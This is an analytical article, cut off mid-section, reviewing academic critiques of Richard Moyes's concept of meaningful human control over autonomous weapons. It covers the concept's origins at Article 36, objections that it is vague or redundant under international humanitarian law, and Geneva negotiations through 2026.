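# Academic critiques of Richard Moyes's concept of meaningful human control over weapons, and the replies

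## What Article 36 asked for and the law behind it

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons that can find and strike targets on their own. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy and law, introduced the phrase in April 2013 and asked states to write it into international law. It wanted people to keep substantial control over every individual attack, and it left states to define that control. Diplomats have argued over the idea since 2014 at meetings in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular kinds of arms. The phrase remains in use, and in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, urged states to act now to preserve such control. Many scholars and military lawyers doubt the standard, and their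 objections depend on details of the law of attack and of Article 36's own wording.

Richard Moyes, who wrote the organisation's fullest account of the idea in 2016, told a UK parliamentary committee that he came to the subject from clearing landmines and disposing of explosives. That background is relevant because a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or a radar echo, and it strikes when the signal matches a stored "target profile". Such a system does not need artificial intelligence. A drone that steers itself while a pilot chooses what to hit does not meet the definition.

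*Key Areas for Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), Article 36's memorandum for the Geneva delegates, gives the example of a commander who fires a sensor-fused munition over a chosen area. The munition searches the area for a signal such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and fires a projectile into the first object that matches. The commander doesn't choose that object, which could be a tractor or a school bus because their engines are also warm.

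### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has three main rules on attacks. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objectives. An attacker may strike a lorry while it carries soldiers to the front, but not an identical lorry full of fleeing civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander who could destroy one parked army truck only by bringing down the occupied apartment block beside it would have to hold fire. Precautions are the feasible steps that reduce civilian harm. The ICRC holds that if a commander could just as well use a weapon that allows a warning or a late cancellation, the law may require that weapon instead of an autonomous one.

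All three rules apply to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. That leaves open where one attack ends and the next begins. For the ICRC, each occasion on which an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object is an attack, and it begins when a human activates the weapon. Moyes allows a single attack to include several strikes on several objects, provided that it has some boundary in space, time or purpose. The difference affects how much his standard demands, since he also holds that a machine may not go from one attack to another without a human legal judgement on each. If a weapon destroys five tanks, his own way of counting might require one judgement, and the ICRC's would require five. (His larger worry is that autonomy will stretch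 the idea of an attack until one judgement covers a whole operation.)

Article 36 of the same Protocol, after which the British organisation is named, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before deploying it, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can do this only if they can foresee how the weapon will behave. The ICRC wants a new review whenever learning software changes how a weapon selects targets.

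Military writers often describe human involvement by a person's position relative to a "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. Human Rights Watch gave the usual definitions in *Losing Humanity* (2012). With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on command. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, or off it, the weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch also counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor had too little real chance to intervene.

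### From a British policy paper to Geneva

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It observed that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human has set any parameters, so a promise of "human control" alone rules out almost nothing. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to give the promise some content.

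The organisation then named three requirements, and said that there might be more:

- Information: the operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, of why an object has come up as a target, of the mission's aims, and of the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting.
- Positive action: a human operator must do something to initiate the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

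Article 36 tied all of this to individual attacks. It argued that control would stop being meaningful once a weapon was carrying out multiple attacks that each required timely thought about the target, the context and the likely effects. The list reflected its view that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, and that the proportionality rule requires a moral judgement by a human being. Article 36 therefore thought the ministry was wrong to treat proportionality as a hard problem for software to solve.

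Article 36's press release *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) announced the paper on 23 April, as the organisation hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, dates the first influential use of the phrase to the following year's memorandum. That date makes sense for influence, because the memorandum went to the delegates at the first Geneva meeting on the subject. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, trace the phrase to the 2013 paper, and they are right about its origin, since that paper contains both the words and the three requirements. The concern was older than the paper. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find references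 to human control in earlier documents and credit Article 36 with moving it to the centre of the debate. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, had warned in 2012 that oversight by a human rubber stamp would be ineffective.

In its 2014 memorandum, Article 36 extended its demand from one government to all states. It asked them to explain how they control the weapons they already own, and to support an explicit ban on systems that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks. It also made the information requirement more precise, so that those who decide on an attack should know enough about the weapon, and control it enough, to predict how it will operate and what effects it will have in that attack. Much of what Moyes wrote two years later builds on this idea of prediction.

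### Two premises

Moyes wrote a background paper, *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, for the Geneva meeting of April 2016, and Article 36 published it. He starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer gives a signal, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Together these imply that there must be human control and that it must be substantive. Moyes calls control that meets this threshold "meaningful", though he thinks other adjectives would serve.

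The first premise reports what people think, and Moyes offers it as common ground. That is a reasonable way to begin a negotiation, and in 2014 Article 36 had judged that no state was likely to defend a weapon free to roam and kill on its own. The premise would not persuade anyone who denied that such a weapon was wrong. The second premise matters more to the argument because it explains why having a human in the loop is not enough. The person pressing the button is in the loop but controls nothing. Horowitz and Scharre, two American defence analysts, accept this example but contrast it with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also acts entirely on information from sensors and computers, but they argue that the pilot is in control because he or she weighs it with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether to fire. If they are right,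 a human can depend heavily on machines and still exercise control, so long as the human has information and uses it.

The premises settle only the two extreme cases. A state cannot work out from them how much more a commander must understand than the person at the button, and Moyes does not claim that it can.

### The four key elements

Moyes divides control into four elements to give states something to negotiate about. He developed them with the political scientist Heather Roff, and Roff and Moyes give more detail in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016).

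The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that it responds in expected ways, rarely fails, does little harm when it does fail, and works in a way its ordinary users can understand. Roff and Moyes would also let an operator question the system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions. But a weapon is predictable only under conditions that someone has tested and understood, so the commander has to keep it within those conditions, and the institution has to maintain it properly and issue guidance on where soldiers may use it.

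The need for accurate information falls mainly on the commander, who must understand the outcome sought (including the outcomes to avoid), the technology and the context of use. Understanding the technology means knowing which objects the weapon will treat as targets, intended or not, and how it applies force, because a heavy explosive endangers bystanders whom a narrow projectile would miss. Armed forces gather most of this knowledge through large staffs and other machines. Moyes accepts that, provided the understanding comes together at some point where somebody can make an informed judgement. The machine should also give its operator enough feedback to follow what it is doing. Institutions have to guard against their people trusting a system so much that they stop checking its output.

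The third element is timely human judgement and action, with a potential for timely intervention. A person must decide to activate the weapon while the information behind that decision is still accurate. Moyes writes only that a capacity to intervene "may be necessary" for longer operations, and Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from "another system, process, or human", on a timescale that may be as short as picoseconds. No human can act that fast, but an automatic cut-out that did would satisfy the element. The human contribution would then be limited to the earlier decision to install the cut-out and the original decision to activate the weapon. The institution must make sure that specific people have the power to act and that others can identify them if they fail to.

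The accountability requirement applies to people and organisations, not to the machine. Moyes insists that a weapon is a tool and that only humans can apply the law or break it. Any investigation will begin with the commander who activates the weapon, but responsibility also extends to the organisations that built and maintained it and those that supplied the intelligence. This is wider than the 2013 version, which mentioned only the people who assess the information and execute the attack. In 2013 Article 36 listed what people must know and do, and by 2016 it had added requirements for the technology that makes such knowledge possible.

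In Moyes's account, the elements together determine how much control there is, and he leaves open how much of each is enough. Roff and Moyes say that where to draw the line is a political choice.

### Area and duration

Moyes commits himself to one general rule: in surroundings of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation means less human control. He reasons that control depends on predicting what the weapon will do, which depends partly on its design and partly on what it encounters. The commander's knowledge of what it will encounter applies only to a particular place and time. If the area is larger, the commander knows less about each part of it. Over a longer period, people and vehicles can come and go in ways nobody could anticipate, or the commander's intention can change while the weapon still acts on the old one.

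As an invented example, suppose that one civilian lorry matching the target profile appears every ten hours in each square kilometre. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for six minutes will encounter 0.01 such lorries on average, while one that searches twenty square kilometres for five hours will encounter ten. Holding the rate of lorries fixed corresponds to the condition of equal complexity, which matters a good deal because Moyes grants that a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small area of land.

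Existing practice fits the rule. Soldiers can program the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that searches for targets by radar, to start searching only at a given point or to accept targets only inside a designated area. The ICRC reaches much the same conclusion from the law alone. It wants limits on area, duration and the number of engagements because the user has to judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful.

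Moyes says that the rule "follows logically", which is slightly too strong, because the rule depends on the assumption that the commander's information does not improve as the operation grows. A commander with live surveillance of a wide area may foresee more than one who fires into a narrow area without seeing it. With that assumption stated, the rule is sound, and a military lawyer can use it to rank two uses of the same weapon by how much control each allows. It does not set the size or duration at which control becomes too little.

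Critics have raised three objections. The first is that the standard is vague, because states can all endorse "meaningful" control while meaning incompatible things by it. The second is that it is redundant, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already require whatever human judgement a lawful attack needs. The third is that it is unworkable, because it seems to demand information, time and the power to recall a weapon, and commanders in real combat often lack at least one of these.

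## Is the standard too vague?

Critics who call meaningful human control vague complain that the phrase has no agreed meaning and that Article 36 used it inconsistently. Their most serious complaint is that agreeing on the phrase lets states hide their disagreement about what they will allow. Moyes answered the charge of vagueness in 2016, but his answer addresses the lack of an agreed meaning better than it addresses the hidden disagreement.

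### What the phrase leaves open

Crootof imagines three states that all support the standard. State X takes it to require an informed person's approval of each action the weapon might take. State Y requires only that an operator can watch the weapon and veto its actions. State Z thinks the original programming counts as enough control. A weapon that searches for tanks for an hour with nobody watching would satisfy only State Z, yet all three could sign a declaration in favour of meaningful human control. Crootof also cites an observer at the 2014 Geneva meeting who heard an American delegate imply State Z's view, that humans would of course control autonomous weapons because the people who create them are responsible for the programming.

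The example is a somewhat weaker objection to Moyes's 2016 paper. He would reject State Z's reading, because his key elements require someone who knows the time and place of the particular attack, and a programmer doesn't. He doesn't require what State X does either, since he allows one attack to include several strikes. But a government can endorse the phrase "meaningful human control" without endorsing his paper, so the phrase itself is still open to the objection that it is too vague.

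The standard also leaves unclear who has to exercise control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a squad that enters a building to kill enemy combatants. A senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether the person in the room is a civilian. All of them control the use of force in some way. An army could replace the soldiers with an autonomous weapon and keep meaningful human control if the senior commander's rules are enough, but not if the soldier's decision is required.

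Article 36 answers that control must cover each individual attack, so whoever plans or decides on that attack must exercise it. Moyes's reason is that a person who judges a large operation only as a whole might approve it for its expected overall results, even though it contains individual actions that would be unlawful. The answer is good to the extent that the word "attack" is clear, but Moyes and the ICRC count attacks differently.

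Crootof adds the case of cyber defence, where a hostile action can arrive faster than anyone could approve a response. States that accept automatic responses would have to decide whether the standard is lower in cyberspace or whether control means something else there. Several governments thought such open questions counted against the whole idea. The chair of the 2015 Geneva meeting recorded their view, in a report Crootof quotes, that the concept was "too vague, subjective and unclear", and a worry that as a legal criterion it would bring ambiguity into the existing law on targeting.

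### Two uses in the 2013 paper

Masoud Zamani, who teaches international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that Article 36 used the phrase inconsistently. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) He points out that Article 36 first asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and on the next page asked it not to develop systems that could attack without such control. Zamani thinks the first request resembles the legal duty to review new weapons. He argues that in the second, the phrase becomes a prohibition and comes close to defining a fully autonomous weapon.

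The two requests are more compatible than he suggests. A government can require brakes on every car and also forbid cars without them. The comparison with weapon reviews is also doubtful, because states review a weapon before deploying it, while the organisation Article 36 was asking about control over each attack.

Still, it is unclear whether "without meaningful human control" describes a weapon or a way of using it. Suppose a commander fires a sensor-fused munition at a column of tanks that he or she has under observation, and later fires an identical one into a town that nobody has looked at. The distinction matters because the commander plausibly has control in the first attack but not in the second. In 2016 Moyes said the phrase could describe either the weapon or its use. Article 36 also proposed that states define LAWS as weapons with elements of autonomy that operate without the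 necessary human control. Almost anyone could accept a ban on LAWS under that definition, because it would cover only unacceptable systems, and the whole dispute would then be about the word "necessary".

### Agreement that hides disagreement

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition the phrase could become an "empty platitude". At best, they thought, it would shift the debate to what "meaningful" means. They were more worried that it would seem to settle the problems of autonomy while each government kept its own view, leading to bad policy.

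Russia and Austria later gave a fair illustration at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia's delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the laws of war, but saw no convincing case for new restrictions and held that the forms and methods of control "should be left up to states to decide". Austria's delegate insisted that humans must always remain in control, but wanted a protocol to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones and warned that many differing national approaches would undermine the law. Both governments favour human control, but they disagree about whether each state should decide what form it takes.

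Defining the standard does not fully remove its vagueness. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that operators should make informed and conscious decisions, that they should have sufficient information to ensure that they act lawfully, and that good design, testing and training should give them effective control of the weapon. Crootof replied that states would now argue about what makes a decision informed, information sufficient or training proper. She still considers this a more productive argument, and she is probably right. Two military lawyers can discuss how old a surveillance picture may be before it is no longer sufficient, but it is hard to know where they would begin with "meaningful".

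### Moyes's reply

Moyes replies that "meaningful" is only his name for the threshold that his two premises establish, and he leaves where it sits to negotiation. He argues that the vagueness isn't peculiar to his word, since "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would each leave open the same question of which elements of control the international community will insist on. He concludes that critics who focus on the word "miss the point", because the task is to set out those elements.

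He also suspects that some diplomats dislike the phrase because no state came up with it. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether they are right.

This is a good reply to the complaint that the phrase has no agreed meaning. Article 36 was asking states to define it together, so the fact that they haven't yet done so is no objection to the request. The reply is much weaker against the worry that the phrase hides disagreement. An open term is useful in a negotiation only if the parties go on to define it, and nothing in the phrase obliges a government that endorses it to do so.

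The claim that the adjectives are interchangeable is also slightly too strong. Moyes says he prefers "meaningful" because it is general, while "appropriate" depends on context, and because it comes from a principle, while "effective" and "sufficient" concern an outcome. He also says it suggests human meaning instead of something administrative or technical. If these differences matter, the adjectives are not interchangeable.

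### The American wording

The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", from Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It objects mainly to the word "control". Zamani quotes the American view that talk of control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties. On that view, no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, because a computer might perform some functions better than a person.

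Heather Roff, who developed the key elements with Moyes, thinks the two sides are saying the same thing. She first made this argument to the Geneva delegates in December 2016 and restated it in *Magnifying human confusion*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay written just after a 2024 conference in Vienna. Like Moyes, the American Law of War Manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people, not weapons. American doctrine also has its own idea of control, made up of "positive" control, the assurance that forces will carry out authorised instructions, and "negative" control, the prevention of unauthorised use. To Roff, meaningful human control is a set of rules and processes that people create and run. She says it never meant physical control, which nobody has had over any weapon after its release, from the sling onwards.

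The directive's contents support her. Horowitz and Scharre list its requirements, which include realistic testing, an interface trained operators can understand, procedures for switching functions on and off, limits on operating time, and training. Most of these would fit under Moyes's key elements.

In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 explained why it kept the word "control". It accepted the need for judgement, but described control as the mechanism that carries a person's judgement into the working of the machine. Suppose a commander judges at noon that only military traffic is using a road, and releases a weapon to search it until midnight. At six o'clock refugees start to use the road, and the commander's judgement, though sound at noon, no longer governs what the weapon does. A defender of the American wording could answer that releasing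 the weapon for twelve hours was poor judgement. If "judgment" includes judging how long information will stay accurate, the two phrases mean nearly the same thing.

Two differences remain. First, an "appropriate" level could in principle be very low, or even zero for a function that a computer performs better, whereas Moyes's first premise excludes the application of force with no human control. Second, the American phrase covers "the use of force", which might be a single shot or a month of operations, whereas Article 36 always added "over individual attacks". Roff herself says that Moyes was clear about this unit from the outset. She is right that the two sides would ask for similar engineering and training, but a government could satisfy the American wording with one careful judgement about a long operation, which Moyes wanted to rule out.

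### Crootof's case for an open term

Crootof, who cites Moyes's 2016 paper in support, argues that the imprecision may be a strength. International law depends on the consent of states, which often find it easier to accept a broad principle and work out its content later. They could agree that everyone has a right to life, for example, while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. An open phrase also lets engineers, activists and philosophers join a discussion that technical language would leave to lawyers. She also argues that a flexible term can forbid the extreme cases now and adapt to weapons that nobody has yet designed.

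Her best argument is that the existing law on weapons is just as open to interpretation. It forbids weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate", meaning that nobody could use them to attack lawful targets while sparing unlawful ones. It also forbids weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Both rules are clear in extreme cases but leave room for honest disagreement about the cases in between.

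Her example is anti-personnel landmines. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it, and an ordinary one can do so long after the war has ended. Campaigners therefore argued that the rule against indiscriminate weapons already prohibited all anti-personnel mines. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves automatically, are not unlawful in themselves. The reply makes sense under the rule, because a smart mine can be used in a discriminating way. If it works for only two days, for example, a commander could lay it where only enemy soldiers are likely to walk in that time. Both sides accepted the rule and read it correctly, but they disagreed about a case it doesn't settle.

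The example shows that an open rule can be useful. Defenders of mines had to explain how a mine could spare civilians, and their explanation relied on a time limit much like the ones Moyes wants. But the campaigners got their ban through a separate treaty rather than by interpreting the old rule. That treaty, concluded in Ottawa in 1997, explicitly forbids anti-personnel mines, and the United States has not joined it. If meaningful human control follows the same course, the principle will shape the debate, but states that want a specific prohibition will still have to write one.

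Crootof expects the term to become more concrete as governments apply it in their legal reviews of new weapons. But this practice will do little to create a shared meaning if governments cannot see one another's reviews, and the diplomats' draft of December 2025 would only encourage them to exchange review practices voluntarily, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. Crootof defends the term's openness, but she would reject any reading that weakens the existing rules on attacks.

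### Roff's criticism of Article 36

Roff's harsher criticism is that Article 36 contributed little to the content of meaningful human control after 2013. She says it did not explain how the idea related to international law, or how armed forces should build it into doctrine and training. She finds this unsurprising, because Moyes "privately" called the idea a "political concept", designed to get states to discuss a binding prohibition.

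We have only Roff's word for the private conversation, though she worked closely with Moyes. His published position is similar. He wrote in 2016 that Article 36 had always presented the phrase as a way to structure a productive debate, not as its conclusion. Roff adds that the purpose of the debate was a ban, but Article 36 had openly asked states for one in 2014. Its 2017 paper even described the choice of terms and definitions as "primarily a political rather than a technical question" at that stage. Her report therefore reveals no hidden motive. It does make the phrase harder to defend as a finished legal test, but Moyes had not claimed it was one.

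Her charge of thin content is only partly fair, because Moyes's 2016 paper has a long section on the law of attack, and Roff co-wrote a more detailed one with him that same year. Her criticisms about doctrine and training are stronger, and so is her complaint that ten years of debate had not produced "much clarity on any issues".

### What states have put in its place

Article 36 went furthest towards filling the gap in 2017. It called "meaningful human control" a "placeholder" for the recognition that some control is necessary and needs further definition. It proposed a broad legal principle, with subsidiary tests that states would apply when they review a weapon. Reviewers would ask whether the target profile is specific enough, and which other objects or people might match it. They would also ask whether a commander can limit the area and time of operation enough to foresee the effects,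 and whether the weapon sends back enough information for the commander to decide if it should continue.

The tests interact, so a weapon that attacks any warm engine might be acceptable only over a small area for a few minutes, while one that recognises a particular type of tank could be allowed a larger area or more time. Article 36 admitted that its framework draws no clear line between sufficient and insufficient control, but the framework did give reviewers something they could measure.

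Governments offered their own list in submissions to the UN Secretary-General, whose 2024 report Zamani summarises. They said people should have sufficient information about the weapon and its setting, and be able to exercise the judgement that the laws of war require. People should also be able to limit the types of task and target, restrict the duration, area and scale of use, change the weapon's mission, and interrupt or deactivate it.

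Zamani objects that the list mixes legal duties with technical features and ignores the differences between weapons. A munition that picks its own target cannot return after launch, but accountability is fairly easy to establish because a human launched it. A system that plans whole operations in place of a human staff raises a harder problem, and the list does not settle whether such a system is forbidden or merely needs an off switch. An off switch may also fail, and Zamani mentions Russia's Uran-9 combat robot, whose remote control often malfunctioned in Syria. He concludes that the standard works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test on the battlefield. The item on judgement is also weak because it refers back to what the law already requires and so adds nothing to it.

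By then the Geneva delegates were working on different wording. The draft *Rolling text* (2025) from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and never uses "meaningful". The new phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", Article 36's term. "Context-appropriate" also depends on context, which was Moyes's objection to "appropriate". He was right, though, that changing the adjective would leave the question open. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes how delegates spent part of their September 2025 session debating what the replacement meant.

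Under the December draft, states should make sure that a human assesses the legal obligations, and that those responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. They should do this partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

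Crootof's imaginary states can be used to test how much the draft settles. State X could not impose its rule on the others, because the draft accepts, under conditions, weapons that select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. State Y's veto would be optional, because a weapon may have a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism instead of a way for people to switch it off. State Z would not meet the standard, because no programmer can assess the legality and foresee the effects of every future attack. The draft does narrow the standard, largely in ways that resemble what Moyes asked for. But it sets no figures for area, time or number of engagements, and it doesn't require a fresh human judgement for each attack.

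The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after a final week of changes. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye's delegate referred to the text's wording as "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged the group to attach it to both nouns. Türkiye also stated for the record that these references create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control.

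Some of the practical content seems to have survived. In its August comments on the draft report, the ICRC (2026) singled out four measures on human judgement and control as practical guidance. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted text specifies how people are to exercise that judgement and control. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

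At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but states did not agree to negotiate one. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had dropped the reference to prohibitions and changed the mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

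The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (release reproduced in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Løvold considers it a defeat for the majority, and his reading is more convincing on the question of vagueness. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and because it requires consensus, Russia can block any text that would stop individual states from choosing how to control these weapons.

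## Do the existing laws of war already suffice?

Even if states agreed on exactly what meaningful human control requires, some lawyers would see no use for the standard, because the laws of war already govern every attack, whatever the weapon. One of their claims is that existing law already secures as much human control as a lawful attack needs. Another is that the law requires lawful results but no human judgement in selecting and attacking targets.

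The two claims lead to different conclusions once machines are good enough. A commander might release a weapon that tells tanks from tractors better than any officer, without considering what it might hit. If the first claim is right, the commander has probably already broken the law, so a separate rule on control would only repeat existing law. If the second is right, the commander has done nothing wrong as long as the weapon strikes lawfully, and a rule on control would add a new but pointless requirement.

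Writing from the US Naval War College, Schmitt and Thurnher argued in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that people who want a ban underestimate how far existing law will control autonomous weapons. Customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, would already forbid some conceivable systems outright and severely limit the use of others. They also pointed out that even an autonomous weapon needs somebody to program it and somebody to decide to use it on a particular battlefield, so the law always has a person to bind.

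Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman made a similar argument in 2014. In a passage that Crootof quotes, they wrote that what matters is "ever greater compliance with the core obligations" of the law. On this principle, human control matters only as a means to compliance. The principle supports the first claim as long as machines need supervision to comply with the law, but leads to the second once they no longer need it.

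### Jensen's reading of Article 57

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, defends the second claim. Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must perform it. He wants the "best application possible" of the rules, not just the best that humans can achieve. His main evidence is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which lists the precautions an attacker must take. He examines whether each clause excludes machines.

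- Constant care: armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all their operations, not only in attacks. Jensen applies this even to self-driving supply vehicles. The people who design and use such systems must ensure that they can take that care.
- Verification: those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are lawful. Jensen accepts that machines lacked human-like judgement when he wrote, but he finds no rule under which a machine could never distinguish well enough.
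- Choice of weapons and tactics: attackers must choose those that minimise civilian harm. The duty is the same for swords and robots, so Jensen sees no additional limit on autonomy.
- Proportionality: lawyers usually ask what a reasonable military commander would have judged. Jensen follows the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that this test grew up around human commanders but could adapt to machines.
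- Cancellation: an attacker must call off an attack that would become unlawful. Jensen says every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using either outside information or its own.
- Choice between targets: if several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Jensen grants that this "inherently requires judgment", but he thinks machines may do it well because they can wait and gather information without tiring or taking fright.

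He concludes that Article 57 is no obstacle, provided that states review these weapons rigorously and keep reviewing the ones that learn.

Jensen is right that no clause expressly reserves the analysis for a human. But nearly every step of his reading depends on the machine being able to do what the clause requires, and he relies on weapon reviews to establish that it can. The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57 also poses a problem for his reading. Jensen interprets it broadly, and the negotiating record supports him. Switzerland complained in the 1970s that the phrase might burden junior officers, but most delegations wanted one provision to cover everybody from headquarters to close combat. He infers that the commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle are responsible for what it does. That inference works only if "those" are people, in which case the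 article also places the duty to verify, choose and refrain on people.

Jensen supports the broad reading with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot attacks in bad weather without ever seeing the target, relying on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance. Ekelhof concludes that control in modern targeting is spread across many people, and Jensen uses the case against Moyes's premise about the person at the "fire" button. But a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular target before the mission. Somebody had therefore judged the attack, and Moyes allows for that person to be someone other than the pilot.

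Jensen's *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020) also surveys governments' views and finds no consensus on the legal role of human decisions. Greece and Germany thought the law required some human control. The Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself". Jensen concludes that the law does not currently require a human decision. The lack of consensus is good evidence that states have not created a new customary rule, but it doesn't settle what Article 57 means, because the parties to a treaty can disagree about a duty it already imposes.

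### What problem would be left?

Horowitz and Scharre asked what problem a further requirement would solve if a future weapon could meet every requirement of the laws of war. They found three possible problems in the writings of supporters of meaningful human control: accountability, moral responsibility and controllability.

The worry about accountability is that a weapon might strike the wrong target and nobody would be responsible, because no human chose that target. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that a duty of meaningful human control would avoid this gap. Crootof disagrees. She imagines a properly trained and adequately informed operator who deploys a well-tested, largely predictable weapon, which then unexpectedly does something that amounts to a serious violation of the laws of war. The person in control is identifiable, but on her account international criminal law punishes only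 wilful conduct, and nobody acted wilfully.

Crootof's remedy is a system of "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation, even without a criminal conviction. Her international version would deter serious violations, improve the formal ways of recognising a state's fault, and compensate victims. If an autonomous weapon destroyed a bus full of civilians, their families could have a claim even if no prosecutor could prove intent.

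Her point weakens the Human Rights Watch argument more than it weakens Moyes's. In a passage that Jensen quotes, Roff and Moyes wanted sanctions to fit the wrongdoing "whether intentional or inadvertent", so their idea of accountability was always wider than criminal law and would include war torts. But the liability rules would then provide most of the accountability, and human control would help mainly by making it easier to find the people responsible.

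Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that the gap would count against autonomous weapons only if it were larger than the one human soldiers already leave, which he doubts. A soldier who fires at a vehicle in the honest but mistaken belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and Heller expects machines to make fewer such mistakes.

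Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that nobody can make this comparison cleanly. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so there is no baseline, and an accuracy rate measured on one set of data may not hold in another war. Some errors also involve both people and machines. Bo cites press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as targets for human approval. According to one source, officers spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. It would be hard to classify a mistake made that way as human or mechanical. Bo thinks criminal law should adapt, and she expects it to focus more on failures to supervise and on risks that people could foresee.

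Heller's comparison is a fair answer to someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons because of the accountability gap, but it is a poor defence of existing law because it leaves both gaps open. Crootof and Bo propose to remedy the gap by changing the rules of liability, not by requiring human control. The gap is therefore a reason to think existing law insufficient, but only a weak reason to adopt Moyes's standard.

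### Judgement, mercy and failure

The argument from moral responsibility is that people should make certain decisions about killing even if a machine could make them lawfully. Heller also rejects this argument. He argues that a weapon doesn't decide anything because it only carries out targeting rules that people gave it, so whenever it kills, a human has decided to kill. He also thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. In one experiment he cites, naval officers assessed the threat from incoming aircraft in simulated scenarios. They showed biases such as giving too much weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers were as prone to these biases as trainees.

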